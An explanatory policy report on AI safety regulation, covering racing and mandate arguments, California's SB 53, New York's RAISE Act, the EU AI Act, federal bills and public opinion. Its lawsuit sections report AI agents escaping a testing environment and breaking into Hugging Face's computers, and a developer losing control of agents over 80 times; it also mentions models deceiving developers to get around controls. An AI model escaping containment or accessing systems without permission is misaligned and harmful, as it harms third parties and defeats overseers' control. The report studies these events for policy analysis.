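The promises AI companies have made do not meet these conditions, because they carry no penalties and outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept them. Han and colleagues link their results to "enforceable soft law" and co-regulation, which are more like a law that companies may opt into than a public pledge.

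The more serious limitation is that a disaster in this model hurts only the company that took the risk. At 20%, the two companies prefer to be careless, and this counts as a good outcome in the model because nobody else loses anything. If the disaster also killed bystanders, a law that slowed the companies down might be well worth the 0.2 each of them would lose. There is therefore a strong case for letting companies opt out when they risk only their own business, but not when they risk a catastrophe.

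### Rules that go out of date

Governments regulating a new technology face a timing problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, they can still steer the technology but do not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and it is much harder to change. A government that regulates early may therefore write immature methods into law.

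A mandate can do worse when it requires a specific safety method, because these methods become outdated quickly. If a law in 2023 had required the quick tests of biological knowledge that soon became too easy for Anthropic's models, companies might still be paying for them, and staff would be doing paperwork about old dangers instead of looking for new ones. A company can replace a useless test in weeks, but a legislature may take years to change the law that requires it.

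Even up-to-date rules can also be expensive. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) defends AI regulation but concedes that badly designed rules do harm, giving the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The act raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year, and many small banks stopped offering some kinds of mortgage and credit. Small companies find it harder to absorb such costs, which is one reason critics suspect large AI developers of wanting rules to keep rivals out.

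An AI safety law has to rely at least partly on particular tests and procedures, because nobody can yet measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. Where inspectors can measure the result, as with exhaust emissions, the law can require that result and let companies work out how to achieve it. Abiri credits one such law, California's mandate for zero-emission vehicles, with helping to start the electric car industry.

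Regulators can also become faster. According to Abiri, the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Under those reforms, drug companies paid fees for reviews and the agency worked to fixed deadlines. An AI regulator with enough staff and the power to revise its own technical standards could avoid much of the delay of changing a law.

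Some rules become outdated faster than others. A list of approved tests may be obsolete within a year, and so may a threshold that compares new models with a particular old one, as the July 2023 promises did with GPT-4. A duty to report serious accidents or to protect model weights from theft should last much longer because it does not depend on how current models work. The risk of outdated rules is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes. It is a much weaker reason to have no mandate, since unregulated companies can also get stuck with bad practices, and some accidents cannot be undone.

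### Developers abroad

A national law does not bind every developer. It can cover foreign companies that sell in the country, but it cannot easily stop someone from downloading a foreign model whose weights are public. This matters most for weakest-link problems such as misuse, where one unrestricted foreign model can undo the benefit of requiring domestic models to strictly refuse harmful requests.

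The larger fear is that rules will make a country lose its lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the strongest case for this view before criticising it. Suppose developers can build AGI soon, and whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. If a hostile authoritarian state is also racing, or probably will, then a country that comes second could lose its freedom. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced American policy, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake."

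Supporters of this view can accept that AI is dangerous and still argue that slowing down does little for safety, because researchers need powerful models to study and may need them as assistants. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, even a short lead could become overwhelming, and a mandate that delays developers by six months might decide who wins. Abiri quotes Vice President JD Vance's 2025 warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry." OpenAI also told the government that year that rules could endanger the American lead, though by September 2026 it was calling for mandatory national safety requirements.

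Abiri replies that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if the lead would last, the rules would slow development substantially, and winning without them would make the country safer. Leads have not lasted long so far. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. But popularity with users is a crude measure of strategic power, and Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026.

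The evidence that rules cause little delay is mixed. Abiri notes that start-ups which completed a British programme for testing financial products under supervision attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But stronger companies may have been more likely to complete the programme. Abiri also presents a survey as early evidence about AI regulation, but its questions to investors were about digital assets, a different market.

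China has also had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, so American companies' Chinese rivals are regulated too. Abiri reports that a required security assessment delayed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by about six months. A delay that long could be most of a country's lead. Whether that matters depends on whether a brief lead can become permanent, which is what the two sides disagree about most.

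Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it can. A country might need to be far ahead to dominate a rival that has nuclear weapons and nearly equal AI, and the rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre. Racing also makes several catastrophes more likely, from loss of control over AI to nuclear war. They express the disagreement as a game between two countries, in which the numbers show how good each outcome is for one of them:

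| Outcome | Racing view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 |

On the racing view, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. With the revised numbers, racing gains nothing if the rival holds back, but it is still better than holding back if the rival races. A country that could not influence its rival would therefore have no reason to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race. They argue that this certainty is unrealistic, because one country's restraint makes the other's more likely.

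The numbers show how much influence would be enough, though the paper warns against reading much into anything but their order. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back if this country races, and *p* the chance if it does not. Racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), and holding back is worth 3*p*, so restraint is better when

3*p* > 1 + 2*q*.

If the rival would hold back 20% of the time anyway, restraint has to raise that to more than 47%. A domestic safety law is unlikely to do that by itself. An international agreement might, if each side could check that the other was complying and impose sanctions if not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects, but these could escalate into war.

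However, most proposed mandates would not require a country to stop racing. Publishing a safety report takes little time, while a strict limit on research speed could delay a country by years, so the foreign-competition objection is much stronger against the speed limit. Some rules could even help a country stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and that only the highest would keep out a determined foreign government. A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model, so someone who believes the race will decide the future has good reason to support a law that makes companies protect their model weights.

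## Which precautions does the law now require?

The safety laws that now apply to frontier developers mostly require them to document and publish their precautions. No statute in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get permission before releasing a frontier model.

Laws that require precautions can be sorted into four levels of strictness. The least strict require a company to publish a safety policy, which may commit it to very little. The next level also requires the company to follow that policy. Stricter laws require it to meet an outside standard, and the strictest forbid it to release a model without permission.

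Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the law only requires the developer to publish a policy, it can release the model anyway. If the law requires it to follow its policy, whether it can release the model depends on what it chose to promise. If it has to meet an outside standard, it can't choose the requirements, but it still judges first whether it has met them, and a regulator may not disagree until after the release. If it needs permission, it has to wait until the regulator agrees.

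### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

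A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping human control. The framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside evaluators.

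When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. The state therefore learns something about the hidden models that, in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, make restraint difficult. But the summaries sent to the state are confidential, so rivals cannot use them to check on each other.

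Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. They may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

None of these duties sets a minimum level of safety. The law has some force because it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the developer doesn't, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. When xAI released a model in August 2025 that lied more often than its framework allowed, critics could only complain. If a company exceeded a limit in the framework it publishes under SB 53 today, the state could take it to court.

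SB 53 still lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from giving up its guarantee to pause. The wording even seems to allow a company to weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the change a few weeks later. A company can also avoid violations by promising less in the first place. Gallagher's complaint that Anthropic keeps its more detailed promises outside its legal framework suggests this may already be happening.

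The penalty is small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law counts as large, and less than half an hour's revenue for one that takes in $20 billion a year. If a safety test would delay a profitable model by a week, the fine alone is unlikely to make the company wait. A lawsuit could also bring bad publicity and several penalties at once, so companies may fear it more than they would a single fine.

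SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and forbids them to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with a very capable model and billions of dollars from investors but few customers could therefore break these rules without a fine under SB 53. This gap matters most for weakest-link problems such as misuse.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In July 2025 they also added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, which they later removed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the think tank CSIS. The penalty section still had its original wording in the copy of the state code that Counsel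 Stack published in 2026.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She had objected that the original would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments, which bring the law close to California's SB 53, on 27 March 2026. The New York Law Journal (2025) had already concluded that her changes would stop New York from going substantively further than SB 53.

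The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definitions and also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it differs in some details. These developers must describe their practices "in detail". That phrase is not in SB 53 and may make it harder to comply with a thin framework. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

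New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can require additional reports and publications through its own rules, without new legislation.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence, because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not whether its models are safe. A company that fails to register risks a penalty of just $1,000 a day.

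New York was still building its capacity to enforce the RAISE Act in late 2026. In September, its new AI oversight office had only just hired its first full-time employee (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

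Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, that also starts in 2027. According to CSIS, it requires large developers to undergo outside evaluation, which the California and New York laws do not. Outside evaluation makes it harder for developers to hide broken promises, but it does not by itself make those promises stricter.

The federal government could still weaken these state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Trump administration has asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override them.

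### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required all companies that supply general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Most must also document how their models work and provide information to businesses that build on them, though the Act partly exempts free, open-source models.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The European Commission can also place models trained with fewer calculations in this category. Developers of these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security.

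This is a duty to meet an outside standard. A developer must reduce the risk even if it never promised to, and the Commission can disagree with the developer's judgement. The standard is broad because words such as "adequate" leave room for argument. Companies can use an official code of practice to show that they comply. The Act does not require permission before release, and CSIS notes that the Act's text does not mandate outside evaluation either. But the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

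CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The state laws cover only mass casualties and very large financial losses, while the European rules also cover large-scale manipulation, rights violations and damage to infrastructure.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these companies on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and did not postpone the safety duties for general-purpose models.

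| Law | Duties begin | Strongest duty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Follow the company's own published framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Follow the company's own published framework | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Meet an outside standard | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

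### California sues OpenAI

California has sued OpenAI over safety, but the lawsuit relies on laws much older than SB 53. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and then served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)), before suing the company on 16 November.

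According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some safeguards when testing models, and that it missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. The company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

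Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a long-established legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community. He also claims that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law by assuring people that its tests were strictly controlled. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, give up any improper gains and pay $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major developer faces.

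The title page of the complaint cites the laws on unfair competition and nuisance but not SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own policies and misleading the public. SB 53 penalizes such conduct only if the company broke its published framework or made misleading statements about its compliance or about catastrophic risk. To use SB 53, Bonta would have had to show that the broken policies were part of that framework, or that the statements concerned a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

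The older laws may also give the state stronger remedies than SB 53 does. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would cost OpenAI $1 million, as much as one maximum penalty under SB 53, and a court might find far more violations if it counted each misled user as one. A court can also order a company to end a public nuisance, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

The lawsuit shows another way a company's voluntary promise can become enforceable. Even without an AI safety law, a state can sue a company whose public assurances about safety are misleading. This is narrower than a duty to keep promises, because a company that openly abandons a promise has not necessarily misled anyone.

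### Accidents that nobody has to report

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face attack. A developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack qualified, and many of the other 80 or so incidents probably did not.

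Bonta is now trying to get this information through subpoenas. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the full set of incidents and answering mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A duty to report escapes that hurt nobody would have given the state a much clearer right to these facts. Complying would have taken OpenAI little effort, since it already had a count.

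A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, came closer to such a duty. Its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. But the draft was less strict than the states' laws in one way, because it left out their category for models that deceive their developers.

### A lawsuit from a nonprofit

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Lotz (2026) calls the case a landmark in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, taking or using data from them and introducing harmful code. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026)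 reports that LASST wants a court order against further hacking.

Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on this rule. Without it, OpenAI might have replied that the agents, rather than the company, did the hacking. If courts apply the rule broadly, developers will lose one way of escaping liability for what their agents do.

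The suit's obvious weakness is that LASST may have to show that it was harmed itself, because the rule concerns harm to the person who sues and the agents attacked Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". This suit and the state's were both at an early stage in December 2026, so neither had yet established what the law requires of a developer that loses control of its models.

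### Have the new laws made AI safer?

There is no evidence yet that any of these laws has made a frontier model safer. New York's has not taken effect. California's has applied for less than a year, and no penalty under it was publicly known by early December 2026. California's first annual summary of incident reports is due in January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. The Commission gained the power to fine companies only four months ago.

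SB 53 was in force when the Hugging Face attack happened and did not prevent it. This is weak evidence against mandates in general, because SB 53 sets no standard for containing models during tests. It requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's controls, but the company decides what to do about that risk.

Even with more time, it will be hard to tell how much the laws achieve. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks. A company that would have published one anyway may change little, except to word its promises more cautiously. SB 53 probably matters more for a company that would otherwise publish nothing, or that would quietly ignore its framework when a competitor got ahead.

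CSIS finds that the state laws that have passed are typically modest and resemble what companies already do, while the most demanding bills have failed. Newsom vetoed one of the demanding bills, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and put duties on the companies that supply computing power.

### What Congress might require

Congress has passed no comparable law. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

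Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with support from both parties. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, that version would have required large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits. It would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that, in return, the federal rules would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

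By December there were three major proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them for the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would make companies do:

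| Bill | Main requirement | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. The other two would let the government block a release. An understaffed regulator would delay safe models under a licensing system, because companies have to wait for an answer, but if it can only block releases, a dangerous model may go out before it acts.

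A licence for releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the models involved were experimental. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company used a model internally as well as before a release. Even this might come too late for agents that escape during the developer's own tests. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which would give a company in Hugging Face's position a clearer claim.

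The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is also the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into development. It could also require human oversight of AI research, in effect banning research that AI carries out entirely by itself. Of the three, it comes closest to the common rule in Gan's model. But the bill would allow these limits without requiring them, so its effect would depend largely on who ran the agency.

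Timing may be a larger problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. In Gan's main example, companies racing at full speed would complete the takeoff period in that time.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further than a licence. It would forbid companies to build superintelligent AI or systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. How precisely the bill defines those traits matters, because a ban that covers ordinary products would be much harder to justify than one aimed at superintelligence.

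### China's planned law

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. If these standards are binding, companies will have to meet them during development as well as after release. China's existing rules come closer to requiring permission than the American and European laws do, since they include the security assessment that delayed Baidu's chatbot.

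## Does public opinion lead to regulation?

Most Americans want stricter AI rules than Congress has passed, but politicians can safely ignore an opinion that few voters act on. Political scientists therefore distinguish support, which is what people tell pollsters they want, from salience, which is how much the issue matters to them when they vote. Support for regulating AI is very high. The issue's salience is low, though it rose quickly in 2026.

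### What people say they want

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October, 76% said the government does too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

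Support is lower on other questions. In October, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 61% of the Republicans it surveyed also wanted more regulation. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Words such as "independent", "safety" and "bipartisan" probably make a rule more attractive than the word "regulation" alone. These polls cannot show how much each word matters because they also differ in other ways. To measure that, a pollster would have to give different wordings to randomly chosen halves of one sample.

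Oddly, the question with a stated cost got the highest support of all, probably because most people don't regard slower AI development as a cost. In a September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

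A poll would test support for AI regulation more rigorously if it mentioned higher prices or a Chinese lead. Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control but differed more over competition with other countries. Support could therefore split along party lines once opponents of a bill argue that it helps China.

Support is high in Britain too. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), and 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. In July 2024 the British government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill when these results came out in March 2025.

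### Companies or government?

Navigator asked Americans to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies got 21%, the same as an international organisation, and 17% trusted none of the bodies listed. Respondents could pick both the companies and the agency, so the poll did not force a choice between self-regulation and law, but few picked the companies even with up to three choices.

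Public distrust extends to government as well as companies. In the University of Southern California survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest over data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. These answers fit a law that relies on outside evaluators better than one that leaves judgement to companies or officials.

### How much do voters care?

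The share of people who call AI important depends heavily on how many issues they can choose. The AP-NORC poll described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) has the broadest question here, and Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) has the narrowest. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff what they thought voters cared about.

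| Question | Who answered | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is this among the most important issues in your vote? (October) | 1,119 adults | 35% |
| Which five issues should the president and Congress focus on? (October) | American adults | 21% |
| Which three issues will matter most to voters? (spring) | Senior congressional staff | 6%, including data centres |
| Which one issue should Congress make its top priority? (May) | 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts | 1% |

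The economy reached 85% on the first of these questions, and 93% of the staff named inflation. A member of Congress who read the May and spring results would have concluded that voting against an AI bill carried little risk.

Part of the difference between the rows comes from their dates. The share choosing AI in Navigator's five-issue question rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Over the same ten months, support for more regulation rose only from 60% to 66%. Most people had already made up their minds about regulation, but they came to care more about the issue during 2026.

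### Elections and ballot measures

AI still mattered little in the November 2026 congressional elections. About 80,000 voters took part in the AP Voter Poll (PBS News, 2026, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*). About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*), leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI. A few days earlier, Gallup had found healthcare and the war with Iran near the top of voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

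A voter who did care about AI had no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. An election can hardly give a party a mandate on AI if voters see no difference between the parties on the issue.

Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 61% of registered voters dislike officials who support building data centres nearby and only 8% like such officials. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states.

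A ballot measure avoids the problem of salience because the voter decides one question at a time instead of weighing AI against the price of food. Data centres also have local effects that people can see, such as higher electricity bills and heavy water use. But votes against data centres restrict construction and do not require anyone to test a model or protect its weights. They could slow AI development if enough places refused, although companies can often build somewhere else.

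### When does policy follow opinion?

Political scientists disagree about how much influence the public has on policy. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) reviewed earlier research and found that opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect, and more strongly on salient issues. By contrast, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that average citizens had almost no influence once the analysis accounted for the wishes of affluent people and organised interests. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened about 43% of the time.

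The two results conflict less than they seem to. Researchers tend to study issues the public cares about, as Burstein warned, so the three-quarters figure probably overstates the public's influence on ordinary issues. Average and affluent Americans also agree on most questions, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. AI regulation has very high public support but modest salience, and well-funded companies have a direct interest in the outcome, so both works give reason to expect the law to lag behind opinion.

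Interested legislators and officials can evidently pass at least a modest law without much public attention. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. California and New York enacted their frontier AI laws in September and December 2025, when few Americans saw AI as a priority. Attention in the United States has since tripled, but Congress has still not passed a comparable law.

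The Senate's 2025 vote on state AI laws is weak evidence that public opinion leads to regulation. The House had approved a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. A compromise had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. Many governors and state attorneys general had also objected to losing their own powers, so senators had reasons to remove it that had little to do with polls. The vote created no new safety rule, and President Trump attacked the same state laws by executive order five months later.

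### What an accident can change

A disaster can get a neglected bill passed. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (Kingdon, 1984) describes brief "policy windows" when people recognise a problem, someone has a solution ready, and politicians are willing to act. The history of American drug law is a good example.

In 1933 supporters of stricter drug rules brought a bill to Congress, where it stalled for years. In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company had checked the medicine's taste and appearance but not its safety, which no law required it to check. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.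 In June 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The lawsuits over OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026 also rely mainly on older laws, and politicians responded quickly. By 23 July members of the House had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 10 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models.

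Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley suggested developers should pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged strict liability when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, meaning developers would have to pay even if they had been careful.

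The senators disagreed on how far to go. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared some of that concern. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Because the split crossed party lines, a bipartisan bill may be possible, but neither party can rely on its own members alone to pass one.

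Congress often loses interest. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that in 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, with little result, and that a bill to protect children online has stalled repeatedly. The Hugging Face incident was also far less shocking than a hundred deaths. But the drug law came about eight months after the poisonings, and by December 2026 only five months had gone by since the Hugging Face incident, so it is too early to conclude that the chance to regulate has passed.

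Accidents don't automatically lead to laws. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their political effects depended partly on whether organised groups were ready to use them. Such groups already exist for AI, and several bills are in draft. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that recent incidents were "our warning shots".

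### Cause or common cause?

If voters and legislators both react to the same accident, opinion and law will change together even if opinion has no influence on legislators. One way to test for that influence is to check whether public concern rises before legislators act, as it should if opinion drives them.

In 2026, public concern about AI mostly rose after lawmakers had begun to act. House members had a bill ready within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, but only 11% of Americans put AI among their five priorities in August, four points more than in December. Most of the increase came in September and October. By then senators were investigating OpenAI, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic in public protest, and company leaders were calling for a slowdown. People may have become more concerned partly because politicians and executives were talking about AI. In Quinnipiac's polls,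 the share of people who expect AI to do them more harm than good changed little between March and September, when it was 53%.

Voters may still have had some influence. Legislators can act early because they expect voters to be angry later, in which case opinion affects them before it shows up in polls. But the spring survey of congressional staff suggests that few of them expected AI to matter in the midterms.

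Comparing states could also help show whether opinion affects regulation. Every senator heard about the same incident, so if those from states with stronger support for regulation were more likely to back a bill, opinion would be a plausible cause. This test is weak for AI because opinion varies little from place to place. In the survey that Millman reports, the share who thought the government was doing too little ranged only from 73% in the South to 80% in the West. Opinion differs more by party, but Democratic legislators might favour regulation whatever their voters thought.

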